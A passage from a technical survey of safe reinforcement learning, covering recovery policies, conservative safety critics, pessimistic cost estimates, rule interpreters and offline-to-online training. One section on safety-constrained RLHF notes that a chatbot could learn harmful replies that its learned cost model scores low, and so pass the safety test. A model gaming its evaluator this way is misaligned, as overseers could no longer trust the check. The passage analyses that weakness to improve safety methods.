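An earlier method, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), needed no recorded violations. It trained a second policy, the *reset policy*, to return the robot to its starting state. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the reset policy's value for an action estimates the chance that the robot can get back afterwards. When that chance is too low, the reset policy takes over before the robot carries out the action. If several attempts to return fail, a person has to reset the robot.

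In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck with half as many manual resets as under standard training. A robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as under standard training and earned more reward.

This method protects against getting stuck, which is different from breaking a rule. If a robot can cross lava and come back, nothing prompts the reset policy to intervene, even if the owner has forbidden lava. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

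### Newer triggers and guarantees

A critic can be wrong about situations that its data doesn't cover. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) therefore built a critic that outputs both a risk and a measure of its own uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high. They trained the recovery policy in advance on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from near-failures, because practising in those situations could damage the robot.

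They tested the method on a real robot arm that was learning to plug in a USB connector. Each method had three training sessions of three hours:

| | Unsafe events per session | Success rate of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary critic, triggered by risk | 35 | 68% |
| New critic, triggered by risk | 32 | 66% |
| New critic, triggered by risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

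The three versions with recovery shared the same recovery policy, so most of the improvement came from the uncertainty trigger. Shithil and Liu don't guarantee zero violations.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does offer a guarantee, and it changes what the critic estimates. In Recovery RL, the critic estimates the danger of a step on the assumption that the agent will keep mixing task and recovery actions as usual. A harmless step can look dangerous because the task policy might act unsafely later. In RECREG, the estimate assumes that the recovery policy takes over immediately after the step, which allows the task policy to do more. RECREG also gives rejected actions a value of zero, so that the task policy stops proposing them.

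The proof divides a total risk among the steps of an episode. With a limit of 1% over 100 steps, for example, each step could have a risk of 0.01%. If the risk estimates are correct and the recovery policy is safe enough at the start, the chance of a violation in the episode is at most 1%. This bound holds from the first step for an agent that knows how the environment works. If the agent has to learn a model of the environment, the theorem requires it to visit every combination of state and action many times, including those that break the rule.

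The approach works well when the safety component is correct from the start. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter with a strict guarantee allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the agents performed at least as well as unconstrained ones.

### Who commits the recorded violations?

Recovery RL's results include only violations during task learning. Before that, the researchers deliberately steered the agents into obstacles to collect data. A violating state appeared in 649 of the 6,000 steps recorded for the surgical robot and 3,466 of the 20,000 for the maze seen through a camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data requires violations but point out that people can supervise them. A slow, supervised touch probably does less damage than a collision caused by an untrained policy, but it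 is still a violation during training, so the method moves some of the harm earlier instead of removing it.

A small amount of recorded data can be enough. For lifting a block, 1,000 steps worked well in place of the usual 20,000. The full set had 363 steps with violations, so a proportional sample of 1,000 would have about 18.

For the USB task, Shithil and Liu set the two thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. Their method had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than running without a recovery policy. If each failed attempt did as much harm as one unsafe event, the harm from the 50 failures would exceed the harm avoided in one session but not that of the 123 events avoided over all three sessions. Harm from collecting the critic's other training data would add to the total.

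Training a recovery policy by trial and error can take much longer. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports 3 to 10 million steps for each of three robots, with every episode starting from a randomised state that mimics a failure. This is feasible in a simulator. Even after this training, the task policy, while it was still learning, could get a robot into positions that the training had not covered, such as lying face down.

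### Training the critic on an interpreter's labels

The surgical robot already got its cost signal, c, from a neural network trained to detect collisions from the robot's readings and joint position. If the rule were given in words, an interpreter would supply c instead.

Old records can be reused when the rule changes, because where an action led doesn't depend on the rule. If the owner replaces "do not step on lava" with "do not step on water", the interpreter can relabel the recorded steps and the critic can be retrained on them without any new steps. The records must include water. They must also continue after the agent steps on lava, which they won't if every episode ended at the first violation of the old rule.

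The critic inherits the interpreter's missed violations. If the interpreter never recognises lava in shadow, the critic learns that shadowed lava and the route towards it are as safe as plain ground. The recovery policy could then cause a violation by steering the agent away from visible lava and onto shadowed lava, because the estimated risk there is as low as on plain ground.

An uncertainty trigger would help only while the critic has little training data on shadowed lava. Shithil and Liu found that their critic's uncertainty about a region fell as they increased its training data from 20 to 200 trajectories. If the labels were always wrong in the same way, more data would probably lower the critic's uncertainty without correcting its errors.

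Random errors do less damage because the critic averages over many visits. Suppose the interpreter misses the same lava on 30% of visits, at random, and the robot then returns to safe ground. The average label on the lava is then 0.7, and with γ_r = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the warning starts three steps before the lava instead of five. If the interpreter wrongly flags a harmless square on 10% of visits, the estimated risk there is about 0.1, which is below ε, so the recovery policy stays inactive. A shield that acted on each prediction would block the robot every time the square was wrongly flagged.

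Unlike a shield, the critic can also use an interpreter that recognises a collision only on contact, because the critic's updates pass that label back to earlier steps. The critic needs records of the steps before each collision, since isolated pictures of collisions don't show what led to them. If the interpreter recognises the collision three steps after contact, the warning shrinks from five steps to two, which may be too short for a robot to stop.

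People labelled the USB failures in a similar way, by marking the first step at which each attempt failed. The critic detected 82% of failing attempts in familiar scenes but only 57% after the researchers added new objects and rearranged the cables. The critic can therefore miss failures even when the labels are correct.

### One critic for many rules

A critic trained to predict lava violations is no use for a rule about water. The critic and the recovery policy must both either take the text of the rule as input or be retrained for each rule.

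Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested the first option on simulated robot arms with rules such as "avoid the milk box". The table shows the percentage of 50 test scenes in which the arm hit a forbidden object:

| | Moving a block | Wiping a table |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 76% | 84% |
| A separate critic for each object, camera images | 56% | 58% |
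| One critic that reads the sentence, camera images | 46% | 72% |
| One critic given the rule and exact positions | 46% | 48% |

The single critic reduced collisions, but the rates stayed high. With camera images, it also reduced the share of blocks delivered from 100% to 40%. When moving a block, the arm hit forbidden objects just as often with exact positions as with images, so misreading the image or the sentence can't be the main cause of those collisions. In a separate test with objects new to the critic, the collision rate in the block task rose from 26% to 52%.

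These critics learned from exact distances in the simulator, not from an interpreter's labels. Tabbara and colleagues had tested how well eleven vision-language models judge whether a rule has been broken, and the most accurate overall detected only 56.4% of failures. A critic trained on such labels would have learned their errors.

Another way to cover many rules is to train the fallback policy on invented ones. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) specified each rule with a picture of the forbidden outcome. During training, they repeatedly picked a recorded observation at random and treated it as the violation. One set of records can provide practice on many rules without a new violation for each. In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy stayed out of the forbidden region from 92.4% of the safe starting positions, compared with 90.8% for a policy trained on a single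 region. The method works only for pictures like those in its training data, so a rule that an owner states in a sentence would first have to be matched to such a picture.

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) describes a system that recomputes its safety controller whenever the owner adds a rule. A vision-language model identifies the restricted area, such as the floor behind caution tape. This avoids training one critic for every possible sentence, but the new controller does not account for any area the model overlooks.

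### Water after grass

Sequential rules, such as Yang and colleagues' ban on entering water after touching grass, are harder for a critic. A critic that receives only the current surroundings can't distinguish permitted steps into water from forbidden ones, so it averages them. If the robot had already touched grass before a quarter of its recorded steps into water, the estimated risk one step from water is about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy never intervenes, even after the robot has touched grass. If the share is half, the estimate is 0.4, and the recovery policy intervenes even when the robot hasn't touched grass.

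Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by giving the critic the state of an automaton as an extra input. For this rule, a single flag is enough. It starts at 0 and changes to 1 once the robot touches grass.

The flag also lets the robot collect data without breaking the rule. If touching grass doesn't affect how the robot moves, each recorded step into water can serve as both a permitted example with the flag at 0 and a forbidden one with the flag at 1. The robot can record these steps before it touches any grass. Goodall and Belardinelli note that such *counterfactual experiences* can speed up learning in their framework. But if water itself damages the robot, collecting the data still does harm.

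Recovery usually ends when the robot is back in a low-risk area. Under this rule, leaving the grass doesn't lift the ban, so the recovery policy must keep the robot off water until the episode ends. That is easy on open ground, but if the robot crossed water to reach a grassy island, every route back breaks the rule. The recovery policy can then avoid a violation only by keeping the robot on the island, so the robot gives up any reward elsewhere. A reset policy that also had to restore the flag to 0 would block the step onto grass, even though the rule permits it.

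A recovery policy can take over too late to prevent a violation. Suppose a slippery grass bank slopes towards a pond, and a robot that steps onto it always ends up in the water on the sixth step. The first step onto the grass is permitted, but it makes the violation unavoidable. With γ_r = 0.8, the critic's estimate for that step is 0.26, below the threshold of 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over one step later, when the robot is already sliding.

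An interpreter's errors about grass also last longer than its errors about water. If it fails to notice the grass, the flag stays at 0, and the interpreter misses every later step into water in that episode. If it mistakes plain ground for grass, the robot has to avoid water for the rest of the episode, even if it has never touched grass. If the interpreter makes this second error on 1% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is about 63%.

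## Starting from pessimistic cost estimates

A critic trained on little data can rate a dangerous action as safe, and an agent that relies on the rating discovers the mistake by breaking the rule. A *pessimistic cost estimate* errs in the other direction on purpose. It starts high where evidence is thin and comes down as evidence arrives. In its simplest form, it is

pessimistic cost = average cost observed so far + κ/√n

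where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and κ sets the degree of caution. With κ = 1, the allowance is 1 after a single try, 0.1 after 100 tries and 0.01 after 10,000. An action the agent has never tried gets the highest possible cost. The optimistic algorithms described earlier subtract a similar allowance instead.

Strict pessimism can prevent the robot from gathering the evidence that would lower its estimate. If the robot treats an unfamiliar orange square as lava and never steps on it, n stays at 0 and the estimate stays at its maximum, even if the square is carpet. The estimate can then fall only if evidence comes from another source, such as recorded data.

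### Why ordinary cost estimates are too low

An agent that is over budget looks for actions with low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. The agent picks the action with the lower estimate and therefore underestimates its cost on average, although neither estimate is biased by itself.

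Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether the critics in Constrained Policy Optimization and in the Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues underestimate cost. During training, the critics' estimates were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 real episodes. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why such errors matter more for cost than for reward. The agent compares the cost estimate with a budget, so the estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms, whereas a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly.

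Gao and colleagues' remedy is to store recent unsafe states in a memory and add extra cost to similar states. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, average cost stayed within the budget of 25 throughout training. When they replaced the memory with a constant extra cost, a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. Adding more cost is therefore not always safer, and it matters which states receive it. The memory starts empty, so it can't help until the agent has entered some unsafe states or been given records of them.

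### Four places to put the caution

| Place | What changes | When the caution fades |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | Higher estimates of future cost for actions that the data covers poorly | As the data covers those actions better |
| Model of the environment | Extra cost where the agent can't predict what happens next | As the predictions improve |
| Budget | A target below the real budget | On a schedule, as with FlexDOME's shrinking margin, or never |
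| Lagrange multiplier | A high starting price on cost | Whenever cost is below the budget |

Only the first two depend on what the agent knows about each action. A lower budget also restricts actions whose cost the agent knows exactly. In the example with two routes, cutting the budget from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of trips over the lava from a quarter to an eighth, although nothing about the lava is uncertain. A high starting multiplier has no effect on an action whose estimated cost is wrongly zero.

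In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym with cost limits of zero and −1. No policy can meet the limit of −1, because costs cannot be negative. With a limit of zero, both algorithms kept committing violations after convergence. With a limit of −1, Constrained Policy Optimization reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, because it made only updates that reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

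He and colleagues searched for an extra cost to add to the original. They started with 50 small random neural networks and trained two agents with each. They kept the networks whose converged agents had the fewest violations and varied those to produce the next generation. The best network assigned cost to the area around a hazard as well as to the hazard itself. With it, the converged policies had no violations in four tasks with a simple robot, but they earned less reward. A hand-set margin three times the hazard's size also worked but earned even less reward.

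These results are for converged policies. The agents still violated constraints during training, and the search trained 100 agents in its first generation alone. The extra cost also remains however much the agent learns, so it isn't strictly a pessimistic estimate. It works more like an interpreter that raises false alarms near real danger.

### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, put the caution in the critic. Their critic Q estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure after an action, and an episode ends if one occurs. Training minimises

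½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)² − α × (average Q for actions the policy would choose − average Q for actions in the data)

The first part fits the critic to experience, as in Recovery RL. The second part raises the estimates for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions that fill the data. If there is only one state and the critic is a table, the solution is

Q(a) = target + α × (policy's share of a ÷ data's share of a − 1)

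With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the critic adds 0.5 to its estimate for an action that the policy would choose 20% of the time but that makes up only 10% of the data. If both shares are 20%, it adds nothing. If the action makes up 40% of the data, the estimate is 0.25 too low. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average over the policy's choices, but not about every action. The adjustment depends on the ratio of the shares, not on the amount of data, so ten records and ten million can give the same result.

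The critic affects training twice. Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one with an estimated risk below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the least risky of them. The primal-dual policy update also uses the raised estimates and keeps each new policy close to the last. For every update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

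failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the average overestimate. The last term comes from Constrained Policy Optimization's bound, with δ again limiting the size of the update and ε the largest change in expected cost. Because Δ is subtracted, a large enough overestimate would cancel the other errors and leave a failure probability of at most χ.

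The bound can't guarantee the limit χ for the agents in the experiments, however. Those experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the last term 1,400 × ε. In the worst case that the proof considers, Δ would have to exceed 28, but the algorithm caps the estimates themselves at 1. If χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, according to a further theorem.

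The experiments are better evidence. On simulated tasks such as pushing a block without toppling it, the method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar reward. One of those methods, which used a safety critic with 20 networks instead of the conservative training, also got close to zero failures, but later. With χ = 0 there were still quite a few failures early on, when the critic was inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider some failures unavoidable for an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal. They also found nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement came from the overestimation and how much from checking each action.

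Using several critics is a simpler way to get a cautious estimate. Networks that start from different random values tend to give different estimates where they have little data. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest estimate, while *Don't Trade Off Safety* adds a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation to their average.

### A penalty on what the model can't predict

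In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict what its actions do and plans with those predictions. A plan can look safe only because the predictions are wrong. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the cost in the constraint with

C(s, a) + κ × u(s, a)

where u measures how uncertain the model is about the result of action a. For a small number of states, they prove that a suitable u keeps every policy produced in training within the budget, with high probability. The required u is large. On a grid of 64 squares with four actions, 30 rounds of training and a permitted failure probability of 5%, u is still about 1 after 100 tries of an action, as much as the cost of stepping on lava. The proof then multiplies u by a bound on future cost. Ma, Bastani and colleagues note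 that no policy may pass such a test.

In practice they use 1/√n for u, or the model's own measure of uncertainty in larger tasks, and adjust κ after each episode:

new κ = max(0, old κ + step size × (true cost of the episode − d))

This resembles the Lagrange multiplier update, but κ weights only the uncertainty. On 100 random 8-by-8 grids, no policy from the 30 rounds exceeded the budget, while versions with a fixed κ exceeded it on some grids.

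They also tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a limit on its speed:

| Method | Training steps | Return | Cost (budget 152) | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive penalty | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 97.6 | 0 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160.2 | 202.8 of 1,000 |

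PPO-Lagrangian had no violations in its first 100 episodes because it hadn't yet learned to run. By the time it ran about as well as the agent with the adaptive penalty, it had gone over budget in 108 episodes. Much of the adaptive-penalty agent's advantage comes from learning with a tenth of the experience PPO-Lagrangian needed.

When κ was fixed at 10, the agent stopped learning to earn reward because the penalty discouraged every unfamiliar movement. With κ at 0 or 0.1, it exceeded the limit much more often. The adaptive version did less well in an image-based racing game where the car must never skid, breaking that rule in 93.3 of 200 episodes. With a budget of zero, κ can never decrease, and the method begins with data from random driving, which has an average cost of 159 per episode.

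Wendl and colleagues add a similar penalty for the model's uncertainty, but they combine it with a policy known to be safe. At each step, their method adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the safe policy takes over after the next action. If the sum reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over at once. This lets an untrained agent act cautiously without standing still.

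### When optimism finds the safer route

Too much caution can also keep an agent from finding a safe route. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two paths to a goal. The short path normally costs 2, but 20 if a guard is present. The long path always costs 4. The agent should keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes under 5, so only the long path is acceptable.

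McCarthy and colleagues trained WCSAC, which limits the cost of the worst outcomes, ten times for each probability of a guard. It found the long path in 60% of runs when a guard was present in 15% of episodes, but in only 30% of runs when a guard was present in 10%. In the other runs, it tended to settle on a policy that took neither path. They attribute this to overestimates of the long path's cost. Their own method uses low cost estimates to choose actions during exploration, but still trains a risk-averse policy. It found the long path in 100% of runs at the 15% guard probability and 80% at the 10% probability.

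WCSAC's pessimism accounts for chance variation in costs rather than missing data, but the result is similar. On one Safety Gym task, the optimistic agent even had a lower cost early in training. However, McCarthy and colleagues don't guarantee safety during exploration, and this kind of optimism can't be used for a robot that would be destroyed if it touched lava.

### More experience doesn't correct a misread rule

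All these methods assume that the cost signal is right and that the agent has seen too little of it. That kind of uncertainty shrinks with experience. A misread rule is different, because the interpreter repeats the same mistake on every visit. Suppose the interpreter recognises lava in the open but overlooks it in shadow, and the agent uses the simple formula with κ = 1:

| Visits | Plain ground | Recognised lava | Overlooked lava |
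|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| True cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cost estimates for overlooked lava and plain ground are identical in every row. Pessimistic estimates keep the robot away from the shadowed lava at first, along with everything else it doesn't know, but the estimates then fall where the interpreter misses the lava. If a neural network makes the estimates, they may fall even if the robot never visits the lava, because the network generalises from plain ground that the interpreter treats as similar.

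The interpreter's errors affect the remedies in this section in different ways. If the interpreter is wrong, several critics trained on its output will converge on the same wrong answer. Gao and colleagues' memory never stores a state that the interpreter classifies as safe, even if the state is unsafe. They assume that the environment supplies costs without noise, and for noisy costs they suggest storing states by their expected total cost instead, which averages out random errors but not consistent ones.

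The adaptive penalty fails even if someone counts the true violations and uses them to set κ. Suppose the robot has crossed two squares of overlooked lava 10,000 times, but has visited each of the ten plain squares on a detour only 100 times. The allowance for the lava is 2 × κ/100 = 0.02κ, and the allowance for the detour is 10 × κ/10 = κ. Each violation raises κ, but the detour's allowance remains 50 times the lava's, so the penalty pushes the robot back across the lava.

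### What would keep the caution in place

One option is to run several interpreters and use the highest cost any of them predicts. They can keep disagreeing as the robot moves around, as long as nobody retrains them on each other's output. If three interpreters each miss 2% of violations independently, all three miss the same violation eight times in a million. But if they share a pretrained model or training examples, they may all overlook shadowed lava. Using the highest cost would also raise more false alarms. If each interpreter independently flags 5% of permitted steps, at least one flags about 14% of them. The interpreters could also use different readings of an ambiguous rule, with one flagging only the lava and another flagging everything within two squares of it.

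Lowering the detection threshold or asking for a slightly conservative cost function in the prompt also provides lasting caution. Lou and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.4 on the grid. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch shadowed lava if the lava scored 0.35, but if it scored 0.05, the same as carpet, any threshold that caught it would also flag carpet.

Of these options, only occasional true labels can reveal an error shared by every interpreter. The agent could shrink its allowance only as a person checks more visits. If the person checks 1% of steps, the robot needs about 10,000 visits instead of 100 to bring the allowance down to 0.1. On real lava, however, the robot would commit 100 violations on average by the time the person checked one. Showing the person pictures of squares before the robot enters them would be safer, starting with places the policy has recently begun to favour,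 since an undetected violation that increases reward would draw the robot there.

### A pessimistic constraint and a safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use pessimism to train chatbots. Their method extends Safe RLHF, described earlier, and has three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
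2. Train the chatbot to be helpful, subject to: average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ. The factor K gets smaller as the number of samples grows.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost of the chatbot's replies to the test prompts. Return the chatbot if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the test set has 4,000 prompts, the costs have a standard deviation of 5, and the permitted failure probability is 10%. To pass, the chatbot's average cost must be below about −0.1. The pessimistic constraint in step 2 makes the chatbot more likely to pass, but the guarantee comes from the test. Under standard statistical assumptions, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a chatbot whose expected cost is above zero.

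In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned an unsafe chatbot. This is consistent with the guarantee, although 30 successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 9.5%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. GPT-4 compared replies to 100 prompts and judged those from the method less harmful than those from Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

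The guarantee covers only the chatbot that the method returns. Policies from earlier in training may produce any number of harmful replies. If nobody receives those replies, they may do no damage, but an agent that can send emails or edit websites during training could harm people before the test. The guarantee also limits the average cost, not the cost of each reply, and it assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts.

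A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues measure cost in the test with the same learned model that they use in training. A chatbot that has learned to produce harmful replies to which this model gives low costs will pass, and a larger test set would make the average cost more precise without correcting this error. The limit of zero is also partly arbitrary, because the cost model learns only from comparisons between two replies. Adding 5 to all its costs would fit the training data equally well but could change the test result.

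People could label the test replies instead. That is feasible for one finished chatbot, but doing the same throughout training would require new labels after every update.

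## Learning from recorded data before acting

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records takes no actions during training, so its training can't cause new violations. The records might come from people steering a robot or from an older controller. Any violations in them, such as those in the data for Recovery RL, POLCO and TTCT, happened before training began.

The drawback of learning from recorded data is that the agent can't discover its mistakes during training. If a robot trained this way wrongly treats a square as harmless, it finds out only after deployment, whereas a robot that learns by trial and error finds out when it steps there during training.

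*Offline safe reinforcement learning* therefore adds a second limit to the constrained problem:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d and D(π, π_β) ≤ ε

Here π_β is the policy that produced the records, and D measures how much the new policy differs from it. The second limit keeps the agent close to actions that the records support, because estimates of reward and cost are unreliable for other actions.

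### How one offline algorithm works

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe a recent algorithm called FOCAL. It first gives each recorded state a label h, which is −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it has some. It then trains a *hazard critic*, which estimates the worst label that will follow an action if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, the critic moves its estimate towards

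target = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V(s′))

V(s′) is roughly the critic's estimate for the safest actions recorded in s′. Searching all possible actions instead would tend to select unrecorded ones whose danger the critic underestimates.

A positive estimate means the agent can no longer avoid a violation. For a robot sliding towards lava k steps away, the exact value is −1 + 26γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is positive up to 324 steps from the lava, compared with five steps in the earlier Recovery RL example.

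A separate critic estimates reward. The policy then learns to reproduce each recorded action with a small change, by minimising

- (distance from the recorded action)² − λ_r × estimated reward, if the state is still safe;
- (distance from the recorded action)² + λ_h × estimated hazard, if a violation looks unavoidable.

The weights λ_r and λ_h control how far the policy moves from the records. Each record contributes to only one of the two objectives, so FOCAL needs no Lagrange multiplier to balance reward against cost. It leaves out recorded actions that look dangerous in a safe state, so the policy doesn't imitate them. After deployment, the policy proposes several actions at each step, varying them less near danger, and the critics filter them.

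### Why the first deployed policy can still break the rule

Most researchers in this area test on DSRL. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a collection of recorded data for 38 tasks in robot control, navigation and driving. FOCAL kept average cost within the limit on every DSRL task that Keswani and colleagues evaluated, and its returns matched or exceeded those of other methods.

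Other recent results are less consistent. The method in *DexDICE* (2026) met the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark. It learns from ten safe trajectories, ten high-reward ones and a large unlabelled set, without cost labels. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares six methods, and only the paper's own met the limits in all environments. The others often exceeded them or earned little reward.

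These failures occur partly because staying close to recorded actions doesn't guarantee staying close to recorded states. A robot that cuts each corner slightly more than in the recorded data can end up in states the data doesn't cover. Its critics' estimates for those states are guesses that were never tested in training.

### From records to live exploration

Recorded data also limits how well an agent can perform, so researchers often let the agent keep learning in its environment. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) still described this *offline-to-online* step as relatively underexplored for safe reinforcement learning.

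Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, studied why online finetuning of a policy trained on recorded data often goes wrong. They trained most of their policies with CPQ, an offline method that raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. Because most recorded steps had no cost, the critic learned to assign almost no cost to familiar actions and a high cost to unfamiliar ones. This discourages an offline agent from taking actions outside the data, but an agent that explores also needs estimates that distinguish safe unfamiliar actions from unsafe ones.

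In simulations started from random states and actions, the rank correlation between the critic's ranking of actions and the costs that followed was −0.25 on a task called BallCircle and −0.24 on CarRun. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship, so the critic was slightly worse than guessing.

The Lagrange multiplier didn't carry over to online training either. On BallCircle, another offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, but online training needed about 0.65. Starting online training at 1,500 would make the agent ignore reward, while starting at zero led to substantial violations as the multiplier rose.

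Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, addresses both problems. Before the agent acts, Marvel holds the policy fixed and refits both critics to the recorded data, no longer adding extra cost to unfamiliar actions. This raised the two correlations to 0.36 and 0.13. During online training, a controller sets the multiplier from the current excess over the budget, the accumulated excess and any recent rise in cost. The controller also adjusts how strongly it reacts to each.

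The table shows reward and cost a fifth of the way through online training, with a cost limit of 20:

| Task | Offline policy: reward / cost | Direct fine-tuning: reward / cost | Marvel: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 55 / 0 | 580 / 19 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 73 / 71 | 331 / 19 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 384 / 64 | 538 / 17 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 1,696 / 181 | 1,344 / 19 |

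The offline policy for CarRun was far over the limit before any exploration. Direct fine-tuning made the BallCircle agent too cautious and increased cost more than tenfold on HalfCheetah, so starting from a safe policy did not guarantee safe learning.

Marvel was within the limit on all four tasks at this point, but the agent had already completed at least 300 episodes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Marvel's cost can spike at the start. They also plotted the best reward against all the cost accumulated so far, which is more informative about violations during training. Marvel accumulated less cost than the other methods in reaching a given reward.

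RBGA keeps the offline policy as a guide and trains a new policy alongside it. Before each step, it subtracts the cost already incurred in the episode from the cost limit. If the limit is 30 and the agent has incurred 25, only 5 remains. A guide action with a predicted remaining cost of 8 would exceed that, so RBGA takes the new policy's action if its predicted cost is 4. In simulated tasks with robotic hands, this kept cost near the limit during training.

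However, RBGA learns these cost predictions from online experience, so they can't prevent violations in the first episodes. In the main experiments, the agent collected 500,000 steps before its first update, in episodes of at most 75 steps. Before that update, the untrained policy controlled about half of each full-length episode on average. This was harmless because the agent trained in a simulator.

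Learning on a real robot needs safeguards from the first step onward. Before exploration starts, *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a recovery policy and a model that predicts failures, then keeps both fixed. On a real robot arm, in tasks such as pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, this reduced the number of failures requiring human help by an average of 73.1% during online learning. The failure model needs demonstrations of failures, so some of the harm may again occur before training.

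### PROCO: learning about danger from safe records

People who collect data on expensive robots usually stop the robot before it hits anything. The records then contain no collisions, so an ordinary cost critic trained on them learns that everything is safe. The records may still contain states from which the robot would have collided if the person had not stopped it.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, by Xue, Yuan and colleagues, introduces PROCO for this situation. After a language model has written the slightly conservative cost function described earlier, PROCO works as follows:

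1. A program tests the function on up to 100 recorded violations, if any are available, and requires it to catch all of them.
2. The program also requires the function to flag between 10% and 30% of the safe records. If either test fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.
3. Several neural networks learn from the safe records to predict what each action does.
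4. Starting from recorded states, the networks simulate one step with some random variation in the action. If any of five networks predicts a state that the cost function flags, PROCO labels the outcome unsafe.
5. A hazard critic like FOCAL's trains on the records and these simulated violations. The reward critic and the policy train only on real records.

One task forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The first function used 0.3 metres for hazards and flagged only 2% of the safe records. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The language model's final value was 0.45 metres.

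In another task, a walking robot must stay below a speed of 2.3415. A function with a 5% safety margin missed two of the 100 recorded violations, because the observation contains only the speed at the end of each step and the robot may have moved faster earlier in the step. The language model had to raise the margin to 15%. Someone checking the code against the rule would probably have approved the 5% margin.

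Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, 12 on navigation and 5 with speed limits. They removed every violation from the training data and kept 100 per task for checking the cost function. They combined PROCO with three offline algorithms. In the table, a cost of 1 means ten units per episode, the most they counted as safe, and rewards are relative to the lowest and highest in the data:

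| Algorithm | Average cost: alone → with PROCO | Average reward: alone → with PROCO | Safe tasks: alone → with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |

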